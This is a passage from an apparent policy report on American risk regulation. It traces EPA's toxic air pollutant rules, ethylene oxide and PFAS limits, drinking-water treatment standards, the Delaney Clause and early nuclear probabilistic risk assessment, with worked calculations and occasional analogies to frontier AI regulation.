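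EPA faced this problem in 1975 with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. It decided that removing "a risk to health that is of unknown dimensions" did not justify closing an industry. Its 1976 rule instead required the lowest emissions that the best available controls could achieve, a cut of about 95%.

EPA did estimate the risk. It extrapolated from what was known about high exposures to the much lower concentrations near the plants, where 4.6 million people lived. Without controls, it expected between less than one and twenty cancers for each year of exposure. At the top of that range, the average resident's risk over a 70-year life would be

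$$\frac{20}{4{,}600{,}000} \times 70 \approx 300 \text{ in a million}$$

A 95% cut would reduce this to about 15 in a million. At the bottom of the range, the risk was already below 15 in a million without any controls. EPA never said which of these risks, if any, was safe.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued over the rule. EPA settled by proposing in 1977 to lower one of the limits from 10 parts per million to 5 and to adopt zero emissions as a goal. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985, partly because of the cost. Another environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenged the withdrawal, arguing that the law required zero emissions.

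In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Bork (1987) wrote for the full D.C. Circuit, which rejected both sides' positions. EPA's lawyer had told the judges that the agency could set a limit of 99 parts per million for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100, if going lower would cost far too much. The court held that EPA must first decide what level is safe by looking only at health. A safe level could carry some risk, but the risk had to be acceptable. EPA could consider cost and technology only afterward, when deciding how much lower to set the limit to provide an ample margin of safety.

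The judges also doubted the estimates that the first step would require. Bork wrote that a straight line drawn from high doses down to low ones shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge". EPA therefore had to start from an estimate that the court itself thought might have no relation to reality.

In *Vinyl Chloride*, Marchant and Brownell (1989) blamed the slow progress on a basic dispute over which factors EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. By law, EPA had to settle both questions for each pollutant before it could require anything, and either side could sue over the answer. In 1985 EPA announced plans to list nine more carcinogens, including ethylene oxide, but it had not set section 112 limits for any of them when Congress stepped in five years later.

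### One in a million and 100 in a million

Benzene was the first carcinogen EPA regulated after the ruling. Travis (1988) reports that the agency proposed four candidate levels of acceptable risk. Under the final rule, issued in September 1989, EPA would first presume that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 100 in a million was acceptable for the person most exposed. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below one in a million, taking cost into account.

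The ceiling of 100 in a million was a judgement about which risks people accept in ordinary life. One in a million was already a common figure for a negligible risk, and the Food and Drug Administration had adopted it in 1977 for traces of animal drugs in meat. Neither number came from measuring harm. EPA treated the ceiling as a presumption and could depart from it if, for example, very many people were exposed or the risk estimate was especially uncertain.

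Congress kept both numbers in 1990. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, EPA must set further standards if a category's first limits leave the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. The law does not state the ceiling as a number, but it preserves EPA's 1989 interpretation by citing the benzene rule.

Environmental groups argued that EPA had to bring every risk below one in a million, the level that triggers a review. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2008, in a case where EPA had estimated a maximum risk of about 100 in a million near a group of chemical plants and left the existing limits in place. EPA can therefore weigh costs when a risk falls between one in a million and the 100 in a million that it presumes unacceptable.

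### The 1990 redesign

Congress listed the first 189 pollutants itself, so EPA no longer had to prove that each was dangerous before acting. Anyone can petition to add or remove a substance, and EPA may not refuse a petition solely because it lacks time or money. Even so, the list has changed little, and EPA did not add a chemical until 2022.

EPA then had to group the sources of these pollutants into categories, such as refineries or sterilisation plants, and set limits for each. The main rules apply to "major" sources, which can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. The limits for these sources must require the greatest reduction EPA considers achievable, taking cost into account. But the limit for existing sources can be no weaker than the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of sources for which EPA has data, and new sources must at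 least match the best-controlled similar source.

Suppose a category has 50 plants, so the best 12% are six plants. If these emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, their average is 5. To meet a limit of 5, the plants outside the group would have to improve, and so would the two in the group that emit 6 and 10. A new plant would have to emit no more than 2. EPA could set a limit below 5 for existing plants if it thought the cost reasonable, but it could not set one above 5, whatever the cost.

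For categories with fewer than 30 sources, the law sets the floor at the average of the best five. Five sources are the top 17% of a category of 29, but nearly all of a category of six, so the floor in very small categories is close to the industry average. This would be a problem in an industry as small as frontier AI. The law also excludes from the 12% calculation any plant that reached the strictest achievable emission rate shortly before EPA acted, so the newest controls do not count towards the floor.

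Actual limits are looser than the plain average, because a plant's emissions vary from one test to the next. In recent rules EPA has usually calculated an upper prediction limit, a level that the best performers should stay under in 99% of future tests:

$$L = \bar{x} + t\sqrt{s^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of $n$ test results, $s^2$ is their variance, $m$ is the number of runs that a compliance test averages, and $t$ comes from a standard statistical table. The six results above have an average of 5 and a variance of 8. With three runs per compliance test, $t$ is 3.36 and the limit becomes $5 + 3.36 \times 2$, or about 11.7, which all six plants already meet. With 60 results and the same average and variance, the limit would fall to about 9.0. As with Europe's road tests for diesel cars, uncertainty makes the limit more lenient for firms, and better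 data tighten it.

When emissions cannot be measured well enough for a numerical limit, for instance because they escape through leaks rather than a chimney, EPA may require specific equipment or work practices. A plant may use a different method if it shows that the method cuts emissions at least as much. But EPA must use a numerical limit whenever it is feasible to set and enforce one. Few laws link the form of an obligation so directly to measurement, although this clause sets no date for checking whether a numerical limit has become feasible.

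For the second stage, Congress first asked EPA to report by 1996 on how to calculate the risk that remained after the first limits, how uncertain the methods were, and how the health of people near the plants was being affected. EPA delivered the report in 1999. Because Congress did not act on it, the law required EPA to review each category within eight years of its first limits and to tighten those limits if they did not protect public health with an ample margin of safety.

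The wait let EPA estimate the remaining risk from operating data, because plants had by then installed controls and reported their emissions. But it did not speed up research on how toxic each chemical was, which ran on a separate timetable.

EPA must also conduct a technology review at least every eight years and revise the limits "as necessary" to reflect new practices and controls. The courts have held that it need not recalculate the 12% floor when it does so, so the floor automatically tightens the limits only once. If the best plants later halve their emissions, the limit for everyone else tightens only if EPA decides that the cost is worthwhile.

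### What happens when the regulator is late

Congress expected delays, so it wrote a default for the first stage into the statute. If EPA missed the deadline for a category by 18 months, every major source in that category had to apply for a permit. The state or EPA would then set a limit for each source, equivalent to the one EPA should have issued. Companies with plants in many states could face a different decision in each, which gave them a reason to want EPA to finish on time.

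Coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, had a simpler default. If EPA missed its deadline for one group of limits, numbers in the statute would apply, including a maximum of 3% leaking doors for most ovens. The law also barred EPA from weakening those limits in a review due by 2007.

| EPA's task | Deadline | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| First limits for each category | In stages from 1992 to 2000 | Case-by-case limits, through permit applications due 18 months later |
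| Stricter coke oven limits | End of 1992 | Numbers in the statute apply |
| Risk review | Usually eight years after the first limits | Someone must sue |
| Technology review | At least every eight years | Someone must sue |

EPA finished the main first-round rules in 2004, about four years late. In 2002, as the permit deadline for the last group approached, EPA postponed the detailed part of the applications, and environmental groups sued. The default made a missed deadline an immediate problem for companies as well as for EPA, though it did not keep EPA on schedule.

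The later reviews have no such default. Citizens can sue over a missed deadline, and Carlson and Burtraw count this right among the Act's strengths. But a lawsuit takes years, and the old limit stays in force in the meantime.

### Did the redesign work?

According to EPA, the first round covered 174 types of industrial source and cut emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year. Even with the four-year delay, it achieved far more than the old section had in twenty years.

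The risk reviews have led to less change. In most of them, EPA found the remaining risk acceptable and did not tighten the limits on health grounds. Exceptions include its reviews of solvent cleaning in 2007 and of a large group of chemical plants in 2020, where ethylene oxide caused much of the risk.

Supporters say the redesign ended a deadlock by letting EPA require proven controls without first settling how much risk was acceptable. Critics reply that it required expensive controls without considering whether the benefits justified the cost. The floor applies to toluene as well as vinyl chloride, though only vinyl chloride is a potent carcinogen, and EPA cannot relax it for plants with few people living nearby. The law does let EPA drop a category of sources that emit carcinogens if no source in it exposes anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. For pollutants with a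 known safe threshold, EPA can take that threshold into account.

The risk reviews do not settle this disagreement. If EPA finds little risk after eight years of controls, the controls may have made the plants safe, or the plants may never have been very dangerous. Telling which is true requires an estimate of the risk before controls, and EPA's range for vinyl chloride shows how wide such estimates could be. The evidence that the deadlock ended is strong, because the same agency under the same Act went from seven pollutants to nearly two hundred. The critics are probably right about some categories, but nobody could have reliably identified those categories in 1990.

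### Ethylene oxide

Ethylene oxide is a cancer-causing gas used to sterilise medical devices that heat or moisture would damage. According to an EPA fact sheet (2026), it sterilises half of all medical devices in the United States, about 20 billion a year. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a proposal to loosen the current rules, describes how the agency has regulated the plants that use it.

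EPA set the first limits in 1994, for three kinds of vent. In the late 1990s, concentrated gas from one kind reached the equipment meant to burn it off and caused explosions at several plants. EPA suspended the limits for those vents and removed them in 2001. So complying with a limit based on existing technology is not always safe.

In 2006 EPA did the risk review and the technology review together and left the rule unchanged. It used California's estimate of how potent the gas was, which it considered the best available, and acknowledged that its own new assessment was unfinished. Some commenters wanted the review to allow for foreseeable changes, such as new homes near the plants. EPA answered that it did not need to, because it could revisit any rule given enough evidence.

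EPA completed the new assessment in December 2016. It found ethylene oxide to be 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as previously thought, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, a New York Times investigation (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). Estimated cancer risk is roughly the concentration people breathe multiplied by the chemical's potency. If a plant's most exposed neighbour had an estimated lifetime risk of 2 in a million in 2006, the new estimate would be 60 to 120 in a million with the same emissions. The plant would have moved from just above the trigger to around the ceiling.

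The new figure is uncertain. EPA says that another statistical model that also fit the data would have given a potency up to two times lower. The agency also used an upper bound, and a central estimate would have been up to three times lower. Changing both choices could make the figure up to five times lower, which would put the example plant at 12 to 24 in a million, still far above the trigger but well below the ceiling. Texas regulators estimated that the gas was more than a thousand times less potent than in EPA's assessment. Chemical companies asked the D.C. Circuit to make EPA use the Texas figure or at least reconsider its own, but in 2024 the court upheld EPA's decision to keep its figure.

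If EPA's higher figure is right, some people face large risks. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Big polluters get exemptions. Your lungs don't* reports that EPA put the risk near one ethylene oxide plant in Groves, Texas, at 20 times the highest acceptable level, or about 1 in 500 if that level is the usual 1 in 10,000.

The new assessment did not trigger a new rule. The next technology review was due in 2014, and environmental groups sued in 2022 because EPA had still not done it. The settlement required a final rule by March 2024. EPA also carried out a second risk review using the 2016 figure, which the settlement did not require. The resulting rule required, among other things, that plants using at least 30 tons a year remove 99.99% of the gas from their sterilisation chamber vents, and that most plants monitor their emissions continuously. *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution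 is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) describes a separate rule that spring, which tightened limits on six pollutants, including ethylene oxide, at more than 200 chemical plants.

### Exemptions and repeal

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a source from these standards for two years at a time, renewable without limit, if the technology is not available and national security requires the exemption. In July 2025 President Trump used this power to give a list of sterilisation plants two more years to meet the 2024 rule. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports that companies had applied by email and counts more than 180 exempted facilities of all kinds by May 2026. Lipton and Joselow put the total at 202 by October, and found that the necessary equipment was readily available and that the national security claims contained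 little detail. In April 2026 one exempted steriliser, near Richmond, Virginia, accidentally released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, more than the 400 pounds its state permit allows in a year.

In March 2026 EPA proposed to repeal the risk-based part of the steriliser rule and to make continuous monitoring optional. It cited the supply of medical devices and the uncertainty about potency, but it mainly argued that Congress authorised only one risk review per category, because the law sets a single deadline for that review but requires technology reviews every eight years. In 2024 the agency had argued that nothing in the law forbids a second risk review. In Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026), health and environmental groups told EPA that the repeal would be unlawful.

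The new interpretation also undercuts the assurance EPA gave in 2006, when it declined to plan for future changes because it could revisit the rule later. EPA now says it meant revisiting the rule only through the technology review, where it can accept higher costs for especially dangerous pollutants but need not reach any particular level of safety. If the courts agree, a health finding made after the one risk review cannot trigger a new risk limit, however much it changes the estimated risk. The finding on ethylene oxide came ten years after its review. Congress could have avoided the problem by requiring a new risk review whenever EPA changed a chemical's estimated potency by more than a stated factor.

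The second stage also needs someone to keep estimating the risk. For decades, people living near factories used the EPA's published estimates of cancer risk from air pollution to hold polluters to account. In August 2026, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that the year's estimates were missing.

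## Drinking water and food additives: limits tied to what instruments can detect

While the rules on toxic air pollutants started from what the best plants achieved, two other American laws tie obligations to what laboratories can detect. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, EPA sets numerical limits for contaminants that laboratories can measure and requires treatment for those they cannot. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, bans any food additive found to cause cancer, whatever the amount. Chemists have since learned to detect traces thousands of times smaller. Better detection let EPA enforce drinking water limits closer to its health goals, but it also extended the food additive ban to traces that posed almost no risk.

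### A health goal and an enforceable limit

The U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations* require EPA to publish a health goal for each contaminant it regulates. The goal is the level at which no known or expected harm occurs, with a margin of safety. EPA sets the goal at zero for many carcinogens because it knows of no safe dose.

Water suppliers have to meet a limit rather than the goal itself. EPA must set that limit as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available technology, taking cost into account. The technology must have worked in the field, not only in a laboratory. EPA lists technologies that can meet the limit but cannot make a supplier use any of them.

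Feasibility also depends on measurement, since regulators cannot enforce a limit unless laboratories can check compliance. EPA therefore considers the practical quantitation level, the lowest concentration that laboratories can routinely measure with acceptable accuracy. Instruments can often detect a substance at lower concentrations, but not accurately enough to enforce a limit.

In 1987, for example, EPA set a limit of 5 parts per billion for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent that can cause cancer. The goal was zero, but 5 was the lowest level that laboratories could reliably measure at the time. Instruments improved, and in 2010 EPA concluded that laboratories could reliably measure about a tenth of that level and named the solvent as a candidate for a stricter limit. By 2024 it had still not changed the limit, and no deadline required it to.

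EPA does not have to set a limit as low as instruments can measure. It can choose a weaker limit if the benefits of the strictest feasible one would not justify the costs, or if the treatment needed to meet it would make the water more dangerous in some other way. As far as practicable, it must publish a central estimate of the risk, upper and lower bounds, each significant uncertainty and the studies that would help resolve it.

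### Giardia and viruses

Where measuring a contaminant is not economically or technically feasible, the law lets EPA require a treatment instead. In 1986 Congress gave EPA 18 months to decide which suppliers of river and lake water had to filter it. EPA's 1989 rule covered viruses and Giardia, a parasite that causes diarrhoea.

A little arithmetic explains why EPA did not simply limit Giardia in tap water. It wanted to keep each person's risk of infection below about 1 in 10,000 per year. Swallowing one cyst, the parasite's dormant form, carries roughly a 2% chance of infection. Someone who drinks two litres a day drinks 730 litres a year, so the concentration $c$ has to satisfy

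$$730 \times c \times 0.02 \le \frac{1}{10{,}000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \le 0.0000068 \text{ cysts per litre}$$

That is about one cyst in 150,000 litres. To show with 95% confidence that the water was clean enough, a laboratory would have to examine about 440,000 litres and find no cysts, according to the $3/n$ rule for events that have not yet occurred. The result would come too late to protect the people who drank the water.

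Untreated water contains enough organisms to count, and engineers can add more for a test. EPA therefore regulated the reduction that treatment achieves:

$$\text{log reduction} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{organisms before treatment}}{\text{organisms after treatment}}\right)$$

Each log is a factor of ten, so a 3-log reduction means removing or killing 99.9% of the organisms, and a 4-log reduction means 99.99%. EPA required 3 logs for Giardia and 4 for viruses. If a river contains one Giardia cyst per 100 litres, a 3-log reduction leaves one per 100,000 litres, which is close to the target. EPA's guidance recommended a fourth log for rivers with up to ten times as many cysts.

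A well-run conventional filter earns credit for removing 2.5 of the required 3 logs of Giardia, and disinfection has to supply the remaining half log. Operators show this by measuring the cloudiness of the filtered water, the concentration of disinfectant and how long it stays in contact with the water, rather than by counting cysts. The inspector thus enforces cheap proxies, each of which earlier experiments linked to the removal of organisms.

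The calibration holds only for the organisms in the experiments. Chlorination was a real second barrier against Giardia, but at normal doses chlorine barely affects Cryptosporidium, another parasite about half the size of Giardia. In the spring of 1993, Cryptosporidium got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee and made an estimated 403,000 people ill, although the city's treated water met the state's quality limits.

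### Cryptosporidium: measuring first, then assigning a treatment

In 1998 EPA required large suppliers that filter their water to remove 2 logs of Cryptosporidium, and it tightened the limits on cloudiness. Its 2006 rule went further and matched the treatment to the source. Large suppliers had to test their untreated water at least monthly for two years, and the results sorted them into four classes. A plant with conventional filters faces these requirements:

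| Average Cryptosporidium in untreated water (per litre) | Extra reduction | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.075 | None | 3 logs |
| 0.075 to just under 1 | 1 log | 4 logs |
| 1 to just under 3 | 2 logs | 5 logs |
| 3 or more | 2.5 logs | 5.5 logs |

A supplier can choose how to achieve the extra reduction, for example with ultraviolet light, ozone or finer filters. It can earn half a log of credit toward it by controlling pollution upstream.

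The test behind this system recovers, on average, only about 40% of the parasites in a sample, and it does not show which of them could still infect someone. EPA uses the raw counts anyway. The first error understates the risk and the second overstates it, and the classes are wide enough that even a large error may not change a supplier's class. A supplier whose true average is 0.3 per litre would still be classed correctly if its measured average were three times too high or three times too low, though one near a boundary could easily be put in the wrong class.

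EPA also limited how much testing it required. Suppliers serving fewer than 10,000 people could start with a cheap test for the bacterium E. coli, and had to test for Cryptosporidium only if the result was high. A supplier that already achieved 5.5 logs, the strictest requirement, did not have to test at all. The rest had to test again about six years after their first classification, so a supplier whose river had become dirtier could move into a stricter class without a new rule. This arrangement would suit a frontier AI law better than a single numerical limit, provided the tests could at least sort models into broad classes.

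### A ratchet on health protection

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to review every drinking water regulation at least every six years and revise it "as appropriate". The Act's anti-backsliding clause requires each revision to maintain or increase health protection.

Because the clause refers to health rather than to the number in the rule, EPA can change a test method or replace a limit with a treatment requirement if people remain equally safe. It could presumably even raise a limit if new evidence showed that the higher level protected people just as well. This avoids the problem in vehicle rules, where a better test made stricter limits look looser. The drawback is that someone must decide how much protection a rule provides.

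In *City of Waukesha v. EPA* (2003), the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's view that a revised drinking water limit must maintain the protection that the current limit "actually provides". EPA is now using that phrase to argue for removing limits on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used to repel water and stains.

### Four parts per trillion

In April 2024, EPA limited PFOA and PFOS in drinking water to 4.0 parts per trillion each, although the health goal for both is zero. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Finalizes New Enforceable National Drinking Water Regulation* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that 4 parts per trillion is also the practical quantitation level. EPA had already used that figure as the reporting level in a national survey, choosing it so that about three-quarters of laboratories could measure a sample to within 50% of the true value.

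A supplier can test less often if its results stay below half the limit, and EPA uses even readings below 4, the quantitation level, to decide this, according to ASDWA's *EPA Finalizes PFAS Drinking Water Rule* (2024), a summary by the association of state drinking water regulators. But when EPA calculates whether a supplier has broken the limit, it counts any result below 4 as zero. If a supplier's four quarterly results are 12, 3, 3 and 3, they average 5.25, but EPA would calculate 3.0 and find no violation. An unreliable reading can therefore justify more testing but not a penalty. This is reasonable because an unnecessary test costs much less than an unjustified penalty.

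For the other PFAS in the rule, laboratories could measure well below the level that EPA considered safe, so health evidence set the limits. EPA allowed 10 parts per trillion each of PFHxS, PFNA and GenX. It also limited mixtures of these three and a fourth chemical, PFBS, because their effects add up:

$$\frac{\text{GenX}}{10} + \frac{\text{PFNA}}{10} + \frac{\text{PFHxS}}{10} + \frac{\text{PFBS}}{2{,}000} \le 1$$

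Water with 8 parts per trillion each of GenX and PFNA meets both individual limits but exceeds the mixture limit with a score of 1.6. EPA states these limits to one significant figure, so with rounding, a supplier exceeds the PFHxS limit only at 15 parts per trillion or more.

Water utilities sued over EPA's PFAS rule. WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* reports that they dispute EPA's findings on feasibility, among other things, but want the court to return the rule to EPA without striking it down. Many suppliers would have to act under the rule. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reports that 1,147 of 10,129 water systems, serving about 54.7 million people, had at least one average above 4 parts per trillion for PFOA or PFOS.

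### EPA's attempt to withdraw some of the limits

In May 2025 EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but delay them, and would rescind the rest. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit in September 2025 to cancel the other limits, and the court refused in January 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action".

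In March 2026, EPA still defended the entire rule in a court brief (EPA, 2026). The agency had estimated that the rule would prevent thousands of deaths. Within days, EPA told the court it no longer stood by parts of the brief, according to Law360's *EPA Says Prior ‘Issuance Of Regulatory Determinations’ On PFAS Was ‘In Error’* (2026).

EPA then proposed two rules in May, one of which, *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026), would let suppliers apply to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits in April 2031 instead of April 2029. EPA had already used the two extra years that the law allows for construction when it issued the 2024 rule, so it relied on a separate power to exempt suppliers, which regulators have usually used case by case.

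The second proposal, EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026), would remove the other limits on procedural grounds. EPA now says it should have finished deciding whether to regulate these chemicals before it proposed limits for them. It did not reassess their health effects or ask for comments on them.

EPA argues that the anti-backsliding clause does not prevent it from withdrawing the limits. It says that the clause covers revisions of lawful rules, and that withdrawing an unlawful one is not a revision. It also says that the limits do not yet "actually provide" any protection, because suppliers do not have to comply until 2029. Community groups told the D.C. Circuit in 2025 that withdrawing the limits would be an "end run" around the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug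 of War*.

Under EPA's argument about the compliance date, every new limit would be unprotected until it took effect, five years in the case of PFAS. Opponents have the most to gain from repeal during those years, because suppliers have not yet paid for equipment. The argument about unlawful rules is stronger, since an agency needs some way to correct its own legal errors. But it also lets the agency avoid the clause by declaring its own rule unlawful before a court has agreed. A legislature could prevent the dispute over timing by protecting limits from the day the regulator adopts them.

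The immediate stakes may be small, because EPA estimated that only three water systems would have to treat their water for PFHxS alone, while another 212 would have to treat it for PFOA or PFOS as well. EPA lacked the data to make a similar national estimate for the other chemicals. The D.C. Circuit heard arguments on the 2024 rule in September 2026, and Jones reports that EPA had finalised neither proposal by 21 November.

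### The Delaney Clause and the shrinking trace

Under the Delaney Clause, no additive can be considered safe if it "is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". There was a good case for a flat ban in 1958, because scientists had no accepted way to estimate the risk from a small dose of a carcinogen, and any limit above zero would have been a guess. The ban also spared the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the kind of dispute over acceptable risk that later stalled EPA's work on air pollutants.

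In 1958, food chemists generally measured residues in parts per million. By the 1980s, they could detect many substances in parts per billion or parts per trillion. A residue that was legally absent in 1958 could therefore become illegal without any change in the food.

Animal drugs were the first case in which better detection tightened a limit. In 1962 Congress let farmers give livestock carcinogenic drugs if officially approved tests found no residue in the meat. One such drug was diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that fattened cattle. In the early 1970s more sensitive studies found traces of it in beef liver, and the FDA moved to ban it. The ban may well have been justified, because the hormone was known to cause cancer in people. But a rule against any detectable residue would treat a far weaker carcinogen the same way.

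FDA solved the problem by defining "no residue" in terms of risk. It first proposed a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million and in 1977 settled on 1 in a million, which Congress later used as the trigger for risk reviews of air pollutants. An approved test had to be able to detect the concentration that carried this risk. For example, if eating meat with 1 part per billion of a drug every day adds a lifetime risk of up to 5 in a million, the test has to detect 0.2 parts per billion, the level at which the risk is up to 1 in a million. If a better instrument later finds 0.01 parts per billion, the meat remains legal because the estimated risk is only 0.05 in a million.

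### Saccharin

The animal-drug solution did not help with saccharin, which manufacturers added to food on purpose. In 1977 Canadian researchers reported bladder tumours in male rats whose diet was 5% saccharin. A person would have had to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the dose. The FDA proposed a ban, but saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and within months Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

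Chemists could measure the saccharin in a can of soda precisely, but nobody knew how dangerous it was. A 1978 National Academy of Sciences report listed estimates of the lifetime risk to regular users that ranged from 0.001 to 5,200 cancers per million people. The highest was about five million times the lowest, mainly because researchers disagreed about how to extrapolate from rats on huge doses to people on small ones, so a more sensitive instrument would not have narrowed the range.

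Researchers later found that the tumours arose from a process in rat urine that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the warning label in 2000. The clause made no exception for additives shown to cause cancer only in animals, because it covers those that cause cancer in "man or animal".

### Les v. Reilly and the 1996 replacement

The courts refused to read an exception for tiny risks into the law. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit applied a parallel clause on colourings to two dyes used in cosmetics. FDA had put the lifetime risk from one of them at no more than 1 in 19 billion, so low that exposing everyone then alive would probably not have caused any cancers.

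Pesticides came under the Delaney Clause when processing concentrated them above the limit for the raw crop, as can happen when grapes dry into raisins. For raw crops, EPA could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. In 1988 it decided to tolerate negligible cancer risks in processed food too. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a case about four pesticides, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the clause did not allow this and that only Congress could change it.

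A National Academy of Sciences committee had warned in 1987 that this double standard could keep new pesticides off the market while more dangerous old ones stayed on it. The committee calculated that a consistent one-in-a-million risk limit for raw and processed food would eliminate about 98% of the estimated cancer risk from the 28 pesticides it studied. That limit would also have permitted some residues that the clause banned.

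Before EPA can limit a contaminant in drinking water, it must find that the contaminant may harm health, that it is likely to occur often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and that regulating it offers a meaningful chance to reduce the risk. These requirements mostly keep limits from tightening just because detection improves. Under the Delaney Clause, however, once a substance had caused cancer in an animal, any detectable trace of it as an additive was prohibited, so each improvement in detection tightened the ban, whether or not it made anyone safer. An AI law that prohibited any sign of a dangerous capability would have the same flaw, since better tests would find weaker signs.

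The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticides from the Delaney Clause. Residues in raw and processed food now have to meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. EPA must add up a person's exposure from food, water and household use. The law also gave EPA ten years to recheck more than 9,000 existing limits, with a third due after three years and two-thirds after six. EPA finished nearly all of them on time.

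The new 1996 law also set stricter limits when data were missing. For effects other than cancer, regulators usually divide the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100. The law made them divide by another ten to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. If animals tolerate 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the permitted daily dose is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, and good data on children can raise it to 0.1. Manufacturers therefore gain from better evidence, unlike carmakers under Europe's allowance for instrument error.

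The Delaney Clause still applies to other food additives, and the parallel clause to colourings. In January 2025 FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye that had caused tumours in male rats. FDA said the dye does not cause cancer in humans in the way it does in rats, but the law required the ban.

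## Nuclear power: from fixed design rules to calculated risk

When American utilities began building nuclear power plants, regulators had to guard against a meltdown, which had not yet happened at any of these plants. They could not estimate its frequency from past cases, whereas EPA could count the parasites in a river before treatment. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left the Atomic Energy Commission to decide what that meant. The Commission wrote prescriptive design rules. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did not publish numerical guidelines for using calculated risk in decisions about individual plants until 1998.

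Under the early rules, engineers assumed a severe accident such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, then calculated its effects pessimistically and installed equipment to cope with it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls such methods deterministic, because they take no account of how likely an accident is. Plants also needed "defence in depth", meaning several barriers between the fuel and the public, so that no single failure would release radiation.

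According to an official NRC history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators at the time did not directly address how safe was safe enough. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed limiting how often accidents of a given size could occur, but nobody yet had a method for calculating those frequencies for a whole plant.

### Multiplying probabilities

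Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a rare accident into steps that are common enough to study. An event tree starts with something going wrong, then branches according to whether each safety system works. Suppose a plant loses grid power about once every ten years and has two emergency generators. Either generator can run the cooling pumps, and each fails once in 100 attempts.

| First generator | Second generator | Frequency per year | Result |
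|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | Core overheats |

The core therefore overheats about once in 100,000 years. Engineers get the failure rate of each generator from a fault tree, which works backward from the failure to the flat batteries, blocked fuel lines and maintenance errors that could cause it.

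As with the two safeguards against grid attacks, the multiplication fails if one cause can defeat both generators. Suppose that one in ten generator failures has such a cause, for example a flood or contaminated fuel. The frequency becomes

$$0.1 \times (0.001 + 0.009 \times 0.009) \approx 0.00011$$

or about once in 9,000 years, eleven times as often. A third generator with the same weakness would seem to cut the frequency to once in 10 million years, but would really leave it at about once in 10,000.

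In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The builders had broken rules on keeping apart the cables of systems meant to back each other up, so one fire could disable them together. Operators saved the reactor by improvising.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began the first probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, which took about 60 people three years.

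The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Reactors of the type it studied had then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the $3/n$ rule, that record could rule out only frequencies above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year, so the study's much lower estimate depended on its model.

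In a summary for the public, the team calculated that accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely as meteor strikes to kill 1,000 or more Americans in a given year. The comparison included only deaths soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer.

The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended using it more widely, but judged the error bounds "greatly understated". They were sure a factor of 5 was too small but could not say what the right factor was.

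The reviewers gave several reasons. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Some of its failure rates came from only a few data points. The team had also smoothed its results by adding 10% of the probability of each category of radiation release to the neighbouring categories, which the reviewers called "plain wrong", although this overstated the risk only slightly.

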